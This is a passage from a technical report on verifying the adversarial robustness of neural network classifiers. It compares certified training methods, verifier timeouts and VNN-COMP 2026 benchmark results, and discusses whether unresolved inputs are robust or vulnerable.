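Kaulen and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict which runs would time out. Every ten seconds, it looks at simple measurements of the run, such as the current bound and the number of open cases, and estimates the probability that the run will fail. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the verifier stops and returns "unknown". A low threshold saves more time but gives up on more inputs that the verifier would have settled. These are the totals for α,β-CROWN over 11 benchmarks:

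| Threshold for stopping | GPU hours | Problems settled | Settled problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 326 | 5,785 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 71 | 5,768 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 49 | 5,744 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 5,625 | 160 |

At the strictest threshold, the verifier kept 99.7% of its results in 22% of the time. The average time saving across the benchmarks and three verifiers was 64%. Ten of the 17 lost problems, however, came from a single MNIST network, on which α,β-CROWN had settled 979 of 980 images. Another verifier, VeriNet, lost 8 of its 176 results on the Marabou benchmark, where few runs succeeded after the first ten seconds and the classifier had little to learn from.

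When a tester stops a run that would have settled an input within the full time limit, verified accuracy is lower if the input is robust, and a counterexample goes unfound if it is vulnerable. Stopping runs early may therefore leave a slightly larger share of inputs unresolved.

The savings also leave out the time needed to prepare the classifier. Kaulen and colleagues simulated early stopping on runs they had already recorded. For each benchmark and verifier, they trained the classifiers on four-fifths of the problems and tested them on the rest. Training took a fraction of a second, but the recorded runs had used the full time limit. For a new network, a tester would first have to let the verifier run to the limit on part of the test set.

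## How many inputs stay unresolved in networks trained for certification

A stronger verifier or a network that is easier to verify can reduce the share of unresolved inputs. Certified training makes networks easier to verify by including a verifier's bound in the training loss, but the resulting networks misclassify more unaltered pictures.

### Training on a bound

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy on the original pictures, and adversarial training minimises it on pictures that an attack has altered. Certified training minimises the highest cross-entropy that a verifier's bounds allow. Let m(k) be a lower bound on the correct class's lead over class k anywhere in the allowed region. The loss is then

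L = log(1 + Σ exp(−m(k))), the sum running over all classes k other than y.

De Palma and colleagues explain that no allowed change to the picture can raise the loss above L, because the true leads are never smaller than the bounds m(k). If L is below log 2 (about 0.69), every m(k) must be positive, so the bounds certify the picture.

The bounds used in training usually come from interval propagation, although linear bounds are tighter. Training on tighter bounds often gives worse networks. *CTBENCH* attributes this to a loss that is less smooth and so harder to minimise.

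The one-variable network with margin 0.2 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) has a true minimum margin of 0.2, but intervals give −0.8. With two classes, the worst loss an attack can find is log(1 + exp(−0.2)), or 0.60, while the interval loss is log(1 + exp(0.8)), or 1.17. Interval training can lower the interval loss by shrinking the weight on ReLU(x), because intervals can't cancel that unit against the other one. If the weight reaches zero, the margin becomes 0.2 + ReLU(x + 0.5), and intervals give its exact minimum of 0.2. But the margin can then no longer level off at 0.7, because that requires one unit to cancel the growth of the other.

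Such restrictions probably explain much of the lost accuracy on real images. In *CTBENCH*, the seven-layer convolutional network CNN7 classified 91.27% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after ordinary training but only 67.49% after pure interval training at 2/255.

MTL-IBP, one of the most effective newer methods, mixes the interval loss with the loss on attacked pictures:

L = (1 − w) · L(attack) + w · L(interval).

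In the example, w = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.88 and w = 0.01 gives 0.60. The mixture can be lower than the true worst loss, so a low value does not guarantee that the worst loss is low. The certificates are still sound, because they come from a verifier that runs after training. With a small w, the network keeps more of its ordinary accuracy, but a verifier that uses little compute may no longer be able to certify it.

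*CTBENCH* measured how many inputs stay unresolved on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by running three verifiers on the same networks. The weakest uses only intervals. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the final margin. MN-BAB, the strongest, uses branch and bound with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table includes a third training method, SABR, which computes intervals only over a small box around an attacked image.

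| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Survived attacks | Unresolved by intervals | Unresolved by CROWN-IBP | Unresolved by MN-BAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.49% | 56.10% | 1.88% | 1.53% | 0.11% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 53.44% | 20.77% | 1.95% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 67.07% | 44.38% | 3.28% |

Interval bounds alone settle almost everything on the interval-trained network and almost nothing on the MTL-IBP network, where nearly all certificates depend on tighter bounds or on search. One likely reason is that the MTL-IBP network has more unstable units. When the researchers sampled random changes within the radius, 1.53% of its units switched on or off, compared with 0.97% for the interval-trained network. Interval bounds could not rule out switching for 3.42% of units in the MTL-IBP network and 1.26% in the interval-trained network.

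An unresolved share of 3.28% is still small compared with the share in networks trained only on attacks. One such network kept 72.41% accuracy under attack at the same radius, but the verifier certified none of the first ten images.

### Six networks, 10,000 images each

The largest recent measurement comes from the 1,000-second α,β-CROWN runs behind the 2026 VNN-COMP benchmark of networks trained to be provably robust. Ladner and colleagues report that Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks for the benchmark with MTL-IBP and ran the verifier on 10,000 test images for each. Three use the CNN-7 design and three use wider versions of it. Two of the six were trained on TinyImageNet, which has 64 × 64 colour photographs in 200 classes.

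| Dataset and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timeouts | Verified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
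| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, the timeouts alone took about 832 hours of computing. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming the main obstacle to progress, because better training has little practical value if the guarantees take too much computation to establish.

The published results include no separate accuracy under attack (empirical robust accuracy), so the last column gives verified accuracy plus timeouts as the upper limit on true robust accuracy. α,β-CROWN normally begins with an attack, so the images that timed out had most likely survived one.

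On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CNN-7's verified accuracy is 5.76 points higher than the wider network's. But CNN-7's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 66.04% to 72.62%, and the wider network's anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. The wider network's true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 12.34 points lower than CNN-7's to 8.57 points higher.

Which network is more robust depends on how many of the timed-out images are robust. If that fraction were the same for both networks, the wider one would be more robust only if the fraction were above about 74%. Subtracting the last column from ordinary accuracy suggests that the verifier found counterexamples for about 10.9% of images on CNN-7 and 10.8% on the wider network. The networks therefore differ mainly in how many images the verifier could certify before time ran out.

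The ranges also overlap for the other two pairs, though less evenly. At 8/255, the wider network would need more than 89 of its 132 timed-out images to be robust to be ahead, even if none of CNN-7's 134 were. On TinyImageNet, the wider network has both the higher verified accuracy and the higher upper limit, but CNN-7 could still be ahead if enough of its 236 timed-out images were robust.

The wider network had 2.2 times as many timeouts as CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 1.7 times as many on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two networks had almost the same number. Timeouts were much rarer at 8/255 than at 2/255, partly because fewer images could still be robust at the larger radius. Even as a share of those images, timeouts fell from 9.1% to 3.6% for CNN-7 and from 19.2% to 3.7% for the wider network. TinyImageNet differs from CIFAR-10 in radius, image size and number of classes, so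 the table can't isolate the effect of the dataset.

These differences are between single networks, and the table doesn't show what caused them. Greater width may cause more timeouts because a wider network has more units that can be unstable, and because each bound takes longer to compute, so the verifier gets through fewer cases in 1,000 seconds. Neither reason explains why width made no difference at 8/255.

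The weight w may explain this. For its own MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10, *CTBENCH* found that w = 0.01 worked best at 2/255 and w = 0.5 at 8/255. If Kaulen's weights were similar, intervals had far more influence on the 8/255 networks, which would make them easier to verify at either width. The pure interval networks in *CTBENCH* fit this explanation. They used w = 1 at both radii, and their unresolved share was slightly higher at 8/255 (0.20%) than at 2/255 (0.11%), so a small radius doesn't seem to make verification harder by itself.

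### Verified and attacked accuracy for the same network

Two other studies, *CTBENCH* and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), report both verified accuracy and accuracy under attack for each network. Subtracting the first from the second gives the share of unresolved inputs. The latter study proposes AD-CERT, which keeps the interval part of MTL-IBP but changes the attack part. The network learns to give an attacked picture the same class probabilities that another network, trained on attacks, gives the original picture. The table lists results for the same CNN7 design on the full test sets.

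| Dataset and radius | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Verified accuracy | Survived attacks | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Intervals only | 98.87% | 98.26% | 98.27% | 0.01% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | MTL-IBP | 99.18% | 98.37% | 98.44% | 0.07% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% | 98.55% | 0.02% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Intervals only | 98.54% | 93.80% | 94.30% | 0.50% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | MTL-IBP | 98.74% | 93.90% | 94.55% | 0.65% |
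| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 93.98% | 94.64% | 0.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Intervals only | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 0.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 3.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% | 3.31% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Intervals only | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% | 0.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% | 0.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% | 0.85% |

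On MNIST at radius 0.1, between one and seven images out of 10,000 stay unresolved. At 0.3 the number rises to between 50 and 66. All three methods reach almost the same accuracy on MNIST, so it is hard to tell from this dataset which method is better.

The two studies used different attacks and verifiers, so small differences between their unresolved shares mean little. *CTBENCH* combined PGD with a branch-and-bound attack, while Melis and colleagues used AutoAttack. *CTBENCH* reports that the branch-and-bound attack is slightly stronger on such networks, so some of the inputs that survived attack in the AD-CERT rows might not have survived it. The AD-CERT certificates come from α,β-CROWN, with at most 400 seconds of branch and bound and 1,000 seconds overall.

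On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the unresolved share has grown as training methods have improved, from 0.11% with pure interval training to 3.28% with MTL-IBP and 6.58% for Kaulen's CNN-7. Across the same three networks, ordinary accuracy rose from 67.49% to 78.82% and then 83.54%, and verified accuracy rose from 55.99% to 64.41% and then 66.04%. A network with a larger unresolved share can therefore also have more certified images.

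Researchers usually choose w to get the highest verified accuracy, not the smallest unresolved share, which helps to explain this pattern. Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT on TinyImageNet with eight values of w between 0.05 and 0.0005. As w fell, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose. Verified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply because the verifier could no longer certify many of the networks' predictions. Near the peak, the verifier already fails to settle some images. The final AD-CERT network, with w = 0.005, left 2.95% of TinyImageNet images unresolved, compared with 0.76% for the MTL-IBP network in *CTBENCH*, with w = 0.05. AD-CERT had the higher verified accuracy, at 28.19% compared with 27.73%. The two networks also differ in their training loss and in the tests used on them, so the weight may not explain the whole difference.

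The ranking problem also arises when researchers compare training methods. Melis and colleagues retrained a rival method, CC-DIST, in their own set-up. Like AD-CERT, CC-DIST learns from a second network, but it matches that network's internal features instead of its class probabilities. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-DIST had 59.80% verified accuracy and 69.97% accuracy under attack, while AD-CERT had 65.20% and 68.38%. AD-CERT was therefore 5.40 points ahead on verified accuracy but 1.59 points behind on accuracy under attack. CC-DIST left 10.17% of images unresolved, about three times as many as AD-CERT, and its true robust accuracy could be higher or lower than AD-CERT's.

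CC-DIST's original results were also better than this, with 64.60% verified accuracy at the same radius. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of the method and the second network might reduce the difference.

Verifying a network a second time seems to change little. Melis and colleagues give AD-CERT's verified accuracy at 2/255 as 65.08% in one comparison and 65.20% in another. Ordinary accuracy is 79.21% both times, so these are probably two verification runs on the same network, and they differ by 12 images. *CTBENCH* compared MN-BAB with OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier, on CIFAR-10. Only 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255, and 9 at 8/255, had a certificate from one verifier but not the other. The two verifiers rely on similar principles, so their agreement doesn't show that a different kind of verifier would fail on the same images.

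### How far results move with the random seed

A random seed determines a network's initial weights and the order in which it processes the training images, so runs with the same settings but different seeds give different networks. *CTBENCH* ran each certified training method with three seeds and reported the standard deviation of verified accuracy across the three runs. The table gives the smallest and largest standard deviation among six methods, in percentage points.

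| Dataset and radius | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

These spreads are small, but so are many of the differences between methods. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, five of the six methods had average verified accuracies between 34.89% and 35.32%, so the seed could easily change their order. *CTBENCH* notes that earlier papers ran three seeds and reported only the best result, while its own main results use one fixed seed for every method.

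Kaulen's table has only one network in each row. The 5.76-point difference in verified accuracy between the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 is much larger than any spread in the table above. The difference is 0.89 points at 8/255 and 0.54 on TinyImageNet, so a different seed might have reversed the order there.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. For MTL-IBP at 8/255, *CTBENCH* reports a standard deviation of 0.18 in verified accuracy, and Melis and colleagues, also with three seeds, report 0.90. These figures are compatible, because if the results follow a normal distribution, a measured value of 0.18 from three runs could come from a true standard deviation between about 0.1 and 1.1. In the runs by Melis and colleagues, accuracy under attack had a standard deviation of only 0.30, a third of that for verified accuracy, so the unresolved share must also have changed from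 seed to seed.

Le and Cao (2026) report much larger swings in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in the seed, stopping each one when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with five minutes per image. At a radius of 0.007, less than two brightness steps, the verifier certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, compared with 0.057 points for ordinary accuracy. For ten networks that detect frost in images of the Martian surface, the standard deviation of verified accuracy reached 11.8 points.

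The small number of images doesn't explain the swings on MNIST. Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and counted the certified images in each half for every network. The correlation between the two counts was at least 0.966 at all three radii, so a network that did well on one half also did well on the other. For the frost networks, the correlation was as low as 0.311, so a seed that does well on one test set may not do well on another.

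Le and Cao compare their spreads with the gains reported in eleven papers on certified robustness. They find such gains unconvincing because the largest was 9.85 points and no paper gave confidence intervals, but this conclusion goes too far for networks trained for certification. Their own networks had ordinary cross-entropy training, which does nothing to keep a verifier's bounds tight. They also chose radii where verified accuracy was falling fast, from an average of 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. In that range, a small difference in the radius that a network can withstand, or that a verifier can prove, changes the result for many images. The certified MNIST networks in *CTBENCH* had standard deviations of at most 0.10 points at a radius of 0.1, about 14 times the radii Le and Cao used.

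Their advice to report the uncertainty still applies to certified training, where recent methods often differ by less than a percentage point. Le and Cao do not report accuracy under attack, so it is unclear whether the seed changed how robust their networks were or only how many images the verifier left unresolved.

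## How many inputs stay unresolved in other networks

Developers train most classifiers for accuracy alone, and developers who want robustness usually train on attacked images. Unlike certified training, neither method includes a verifier's bounds in the loss, so neither trains networks to be easy to verify. The share of test inputs left unresolved for these networks can be close to zero at one radius and more than half at another.

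### Ordinary training at large and small radii

On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, PGD changes the answer on nearly every photograph, so the unresolved share is close to zero however weak the verifier is. The linear classifier from the opening section illustrates the effect of the radius. Its margin can fall by up to 4.8 at 8/255 but by only 0.6 at 1/255, so a photograph with a margin of 2.1 would be vulnerable at 8/255 and robust at 1/255.

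A VNN-COMP benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, described by Ladner and colleagues, shows the change. The proposers mention no adversarial or certified training for its three networks. For each network they drew three random pictures of German road signs and tested each picture at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, probably in brightness steps. That makes 45 problems, each with a time limit of 480 seconds. In the 2026 contest α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved robustness on any problem.

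The published results do not label the problems by radius. But the problems come in groups of five, and the running times fall within each group, as we would expect if each group is one picture tested at rising radii. If that is right, the results for the nine pictures are as follows.

| Radius | Counterexample found | Still open | Slowest counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 316 seconds |
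| 3 | 8 | 1 | 246 seconds |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 4 seconds |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 3 seconds |
| 15 | 9 | 0 | 2 seconds |

At radius 5 and above, α,β-CROWN found an adversarial example for every image almost immediately. At radius 1, it found one for a single image after more than five minutes and left the other eight unresolved. The networks' design may be part of the reason, because their units output only +1 or −1, which gives attacks no useful gradient. Only three tools settled any of the 45 problems. An ordinary ReLU network might leave fewer images unresolved at the same radius.

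MNIST digits tolerate larger changes than photographs, so an ordinarily trained MNIST network can be robust on many images even at radius 0.1. On one such network, the second-order cone verifier of Maleki and colleagues certified 60% of images at that radius. At smaller radii, the unresolved share depends heavily on the network and the time limit. With an hour per query, Bosman and colleagues had an unsettled radius for only 2.7% of their image-network pairs. With ten minutes per image, α,β-CROWN left 19% of images unresolved on a fully connected network at radius 0.026.

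Problems on a large network can be easy to settle if the allowed region is small enough. VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, has 138 million weights and takes 150,528 input values. The 18 problems in its VNN-COMP benchmark range from changing a single pixel to changing every input value. α,β-CROWN proved all 18. Fifteen proofs took between 9 and 27 seconds, and the other three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds. The limit was 1,200 seconds, and a limit of 900 seconds would have left those three unresolved.

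### Adversarial training

Adversarial training increases the number of inputs that survive attack without making them much easier to certify. The clearest case so far is the CIFAR-10 network in *CTBENCH* that kept 72.41% accuracy under attack at 2/255, while the verifier certified none of the first ten test images. Ten images are too few to conclude that its verified accuracy is zero. If the verifier could certify 26% of the test set, it would still fail on ten images in a row about one time in twenty. Even at 26%, about 46% of the test set would be unresolved.

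On a small enough network, a stronger method can settle many of the unresolved inputs. Salman and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network at radius 0.1. A fast linear bound left about 55% of inputs unresolved, and an exact solver with an hour per image left about 18%.

Two benchmarks in the 2026 contest use adversarially trained networks outside image classification, and the difference between bounds and search is even larger on them. One, safeNLP, tests sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 units. Each sentence is represented as a list of 30 numbers, and each allowed region is a box around the lists for several rewordings of the same sentence. The verifier has 20 seconds to show that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The other uses a smaller version of YOLO, an object detector, and the verifier has to show that at least one predicted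 bounding box still finds the object in the altered picture.

SuperSimple, the baseline that runs PGD and linear bounds with no search, and α,β-CROWN attempted both sets.

| | safeNLP | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 1,080 | 72 |
| Counterexamples, either tool | 662 | 0 |
| Proofs, SuperSimple | 161 | 8 |
| Proofs, α,β-CROWN | 418 | 66 |
| Left open by SuperSimple | 257 (24%) | 64 (89%) |
| Left open by α,β-CROWN | 0 | 6 (8%) |

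Both tools found every counterexample that exists in safeNLP, since α,β-CROWN proved the remaining boxes safe. The 257 boxes (24%) that SuperSimple left open were therefore all robust, and they stayed unresolved only because of the method. The results are encouraging for adversarial training, but these networks take only 30 input numbers, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, and a tool can split a region with so few dimensions much more thoroughly.

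The large CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench are at the other extreme. The top network keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The leaderboard lists no verified accuracy, and none of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe uses its networks.

Without certificates, all of the 73.71% is unresolved, and the top network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 73.71%. The range is much narrower for AD-CERT, the certified training method with the highest verified accuracy at this radius in the previous section, at 35.84% to 36.69%. The RobustBench network would be more robust than AD-CERT's if about half of its unresolved inputs were robust. That seems likely, because further attacks have lowered the accuracy of most networks on the leaderboard very little, but the bounds don't prove it.

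### Five verifiers on MNIST_fc and oval21

In 2026, Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on two older contest benchmarks that use ordinary network designs. MNIST_fc has 90 problems on fully connected ReLU networks, in which every unit in a layer receives every output of the previous layer. The oval21 benchmark has 30 problems on convolutional networks, in which each unit receives input from a small patch and units share their weights across the image. Each verifier had 360 seconds per problem on a server with 32 processor cores and no GPU.

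| Verifier | MNIST_fc settled | Average time | oval21 settled | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 47 of 90 | 162.7 s | 8 of 30 | 283.9 s |
| α,β-CROWN | 41 of 90 | 224.8 s | 15 of 30 | 237.1 s |
| Marabou | 38 of 90 | 211.5 s | 20 of 30 | 110.6 s |
| nnenum | 37 of 90 | 209.1 s | 3 of 30 | 328.9 s |
| NeuralSAT | 35 of 90 | 266.8 s | 18 of 30 | 160.9 s |

PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA, settled the most problems on MNIST_fc but still left 43 open (48%). On oval21 it settled the second fewest. Marabou, a solver from Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, ranked third on MNIST_fc and first on oval21, where it left 10 problems open (33%). Convolutional networks would therefore seem much harder to settle than fully connected ones to a tester who used only PyRAT, but easier to one who used only Marabou.

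At least a few runs on the open problems must have stopped before the time limit, with an error or an inconclusive bound. The averages include failed runs, and 43 failures at 360 seconds each would alone bring PyRAT's average on MNIST_fc to 172 seconds, above the 162.7 seconds that Troxell and colleagues report. The same arithmetic applies to nnenum on MNIST_fc and to Marabou on oval21. More time would not help with an inconclusive bound, though a different setting might.

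The server had no GPU, which probably hurt some tools' results a lot. Marabou and nnenum normally run on CPUs, but α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from bounding many cases at once on a GPU. On 32 CPU cores it bounds fewer cases in 360 seconds, so its result of 41 of 90 is a poor guide to how it performs on a GPU.

Results from the 2026 contest suggest how large the effect may be. The program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that more of its units are unstable while its outputs stay the same. Its developers applied it to selected problems from MNIST_fc, oval21 and two other old benchmarks, and entered both the original and the rewritten versions. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 problems on a GPU. So did Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant. PyRAT settled 94 and SuperSimple 52.

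A GPU might still not settle all of MNIST_fc. The Relusplitter developers used results from earlier contests to choose their starting problems and set the time limits, so they may have left out problems that no tool could settle. The two sets of results are still consistent with a large part of the table's open problems being open only on that server.

### Vision transformers

Transformers are harder to verify than ReLU networks of a similar size. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then updates each list several times with a weighted average of all the lists, an operation called attention. To get the weights, it multiplies numbers from one patch by numbers from another and applies softmax, the function that also turns class scores into probabilities.

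In a ReLU network, the numbers that depend on the picture are only ever multiplied by fixed weights. In attention, both factors depend on the picture. Suppose a relaxation knows only that two factors u and v each lie between −1 and 1. The tightest linear lower bounds on their product are

uv ≥ u + v − 1 and uv ≥ −u − v − 1.

At u = v = 0, both lower bounds give −1. If u and v are always equal, their product is u², which is never negative, so the relaxation is too low by 1. Splitting the range at zero raises the bound to 0, the true minimum. An extension of α,β-CROWN splits products and other smooth functions this way, in addition to ReLU units.

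The α,β-CROWN team proposed the vision transformer benchmark, which uses two deliberately small networks for CIFAR-10. Both have fewer than 80,000 weights.

| | PGD network | IBP network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Patches per picture | 4 | 16 |
| Training | adversarial, at 2/255 | adversarial, at 1/255, plus an interval loss with weight 0.01 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 59.78% | 62.21% |

The test radius is 1/255 for both. The proposers ran PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts on the test images, then dropped every image that it broke or that a plain CROWN-style bound could certify. They drew 100 of the remaining images per network and set a limit of 100 seconds per image. Nearly every image in the set is therefore one that a verifier using little compute could not settle.

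In the 2026 contest nobody found a counterexample for any of the 200, and the tools differed widely in how many they proved.

| Tool | Proofs | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 200 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 77 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 89 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 130 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 137 |
| n2v | 20 | 180 |

The result for ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, may not be reliable. ACT reported each proof after about one second, including proofs for dozens of images that no other tool settled within 100 seconds. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, however, it proved only 35 images, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT's method may suit attention particularly well, or the tool may have a bug. The attention benchmark would be unlikely to expose a bug, because a claim of robustness stands unless somebody finds a counterexample, and the proposers had already removed every image for which a very long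 PGD search found one. They warn that the set may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers.

*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier problem with false proofs on these networks, which the α,β-CROWN team found in Marabou's entry that year. For the transformer benchmark, Marabou used Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which could report that no counterexample was possible where one was expected. Until someone confirms ACT's proofs by another method, α,β-CROWN's 123 is the safer figure, and it leaves 38.5% of the images unresolved.

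That share covers only the images left after the filter removed the easy ones, so it is not the unresolved share of the whole test set. Suppose a network classifies 6,000 of 10,000 images correctly, PGD breaks 2,000 of them, and CROWN certifies 3,000. The filter leaves 1,000 images. If a verifier fails on 38.5% of those, 385 images are unresolved, which is 3.85% of the test set. If CROWN certified only 500 images, the filter would leave 3,500, and the same failure rate would leave 13.5% of the test set unresolved. The proposers do not report how many images each step removed, so the unresolved share of the test set for these two networks could be anywhere in a wide range.

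### The CIFAR-100 benchmark

CIFAR-100 has photographs the same size as those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. The contest benchmark has two residual networks, in which shortcuts add the input of a block of layers to its output, with 17 and 19 convolutional layers and between 2.5 and 3.8 million weights. The proposers used CROWN bounds during training, so these networks do not quite belong with the others here, but people often compare their results with those of the transformers.

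The proposers drew 100 images per network, again with a limit of 100 seconds, and removed the images that plain CROWN could certify. Unlike in the transformer benchmark, they kept some vulnerable images, about 18% of the total, so that they might catch a false proof. α,β-CROWN found 33 counterexamples and 127 proofs, leaving 40 of the 200 images open.

If 18% is accurate, about 36 images are vulnerable, and α,β-CROWN missed about three of them. The other 37 or so unresolved images would then be robust. The 18% is rounded, so the split could easily be off by an image or two.

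A similar benchmark uses one TinyImageNet residual network and 200 images, with a comparable filter. α,β-CROWN settled 177 images and Vibecheck settled 178. No tool settled the remaining 22.

### Which comparisons are fair

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of these benchmarks. Differences between the results don't necessarily mean that some architectures leave more inputs unresolved than others.

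| Benchmark | Network | Weights | Images removed beforehand | Limit per image | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | fully connected | 0.6 to 1.1 million | none stated | 30 s | 28 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | residual | 2.5 to 3.8 million | certified by CROWN | 100 s | 40 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | residual | 3.6 million | similar to CIFAR-100 | 100 s | 23 of 200 |
| Vision transformer | attention | under 0.1 million | certified by simple bounds, or broken by PGD | 100 s | 77 of 200 |
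| Traffic signs | units with two output values | 0.9 to 1.8 million | none stated | 480 s | 9 of 45 |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 138 million | none stated | 1,200 s | 0 of 18 |

The transformers have the largest share of unresolved inputs and by far the fewest weights, so size alone can't explain the order. But the rows also differ in radius, time limit, dataset, training and how the images were selected. The gap between the transformers and the CIFAR-100 networks shrinks if we allow for selection by leaving out the 33 CIFAR-100 images with counterexamples. α,β-CROWN failed on 40 of the other 167, or 24%, compared with 38.5% for the transformers. The remaining gap could come from attention, from the CROWN bounds used in training the CIFAR-100 networks, or from the radius.

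Comparing verifiers within one row is much safer because every tool is tested on the same networks, images and radii with the same time limits, though the hardware can still differ. The contest lets each team choose among machines of equal cost, some with a GPU and some without, whereas Troxell and colleagues ran all five verifiers on one machine. Equal cost is the better rule for choosing a tool, but results from a single machine are easier to reproduce.

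In the CORA benchmark, networks trained on the same dataset come close to differing only in training method. All have seven layers of 250 units, and the datasets are MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For each dataset, one network had ordinary training, one had interval training, and one was trained on whole sets of inputs at once. Of the 180 problems, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 127 and proved 25. The other 28 stayed open after 30 seconds, which is more than half of the problems without a counterexample. The published totals pool all nine networks, so they do not show how many of the open problems came from ordinary training.

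## Are unresolved inputs robust or vulnerable?

Each unresolved input is either robust or vulnerable, and the mix of the two determines where true robust accuracy lies between verified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Two simple arguments about this mix point in opposite directions. The first concludes that most unresolved inputs are robust:

1. Strong attacks find a counterexample for almost every vulnerable input.
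2. An input that has survived a strong attack is therefore probably robust.
3. Every unresolved input has survived a strong attack.
4. So most unresolved inputs are robust.

The second concludes that the attack's misses collect in the unresolved group:

1. Even a strong attack misses some vulnerable inputs.
2. A sound verifier never certifies a vulnerable input.
3. A missed input therefore stays unresolved unless the verifier itself finds a counterexample.
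4. The verifier does certify many robust survivors, and each certificate takes a robust input out of the group.
5. So vulnerable inputs are more common among unresolved inputs than among survivors as a whole.

Suppose a network correctly classifies 800 test images, of which 500 are robust and 300 are vulnerable. If an attack misses 2% of the vulnerable images, 506 images survive it, and 6 of those (1.2%) are vulnerable. A sound verifier certifies none of the 6. If it certifies 406 of the robust images, 100 images stay unresolved, and 6% of them are vulnerable.

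A better verifier makes the percentage higher. If it certified 480 robust pictures, 26 would stay unresolved and 23% of them would be vulnerable. If it certified all 500, only the 6 vulnerable pictures would be left. In general, if V inputs are vulnerable, the attack misses a fraction m of them, the verifier finds no further counterexamples, and U inputs stay unresolved, then

vulnerable share of unresolved inputs = mV / U.

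The figure in the first argument is for all survivors, and it doesn't apply to the unresolved ones because the verifier has already removed many of the robust survivors. The second argument shows only that vulnerable inputs are over-represented, and in the first version of the example 94% of the unresolved pictures are still robust. Both conclusions can therefore be true of the same network. Which one matters more depends mainly on the miss rate m, which nobody can measure without another source of correct answers.

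### PGD against exact answers

In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues used a mixed-integer solver to settle all 10,000 MNIST test images for five combinations of network and radius, so we can count the vulnerable images that PGD failed to break. The table gives their percentages as numbers of images and leaves out images that the network misclassified before any attack. The fourth column counts the images that were unresolved before the solver ran because PGD had not broken them and an earlier method had not certified them.

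| Network and radius | Vulnerable | Missed by PGD | Unresolved before the solver ran | Vulnerable share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
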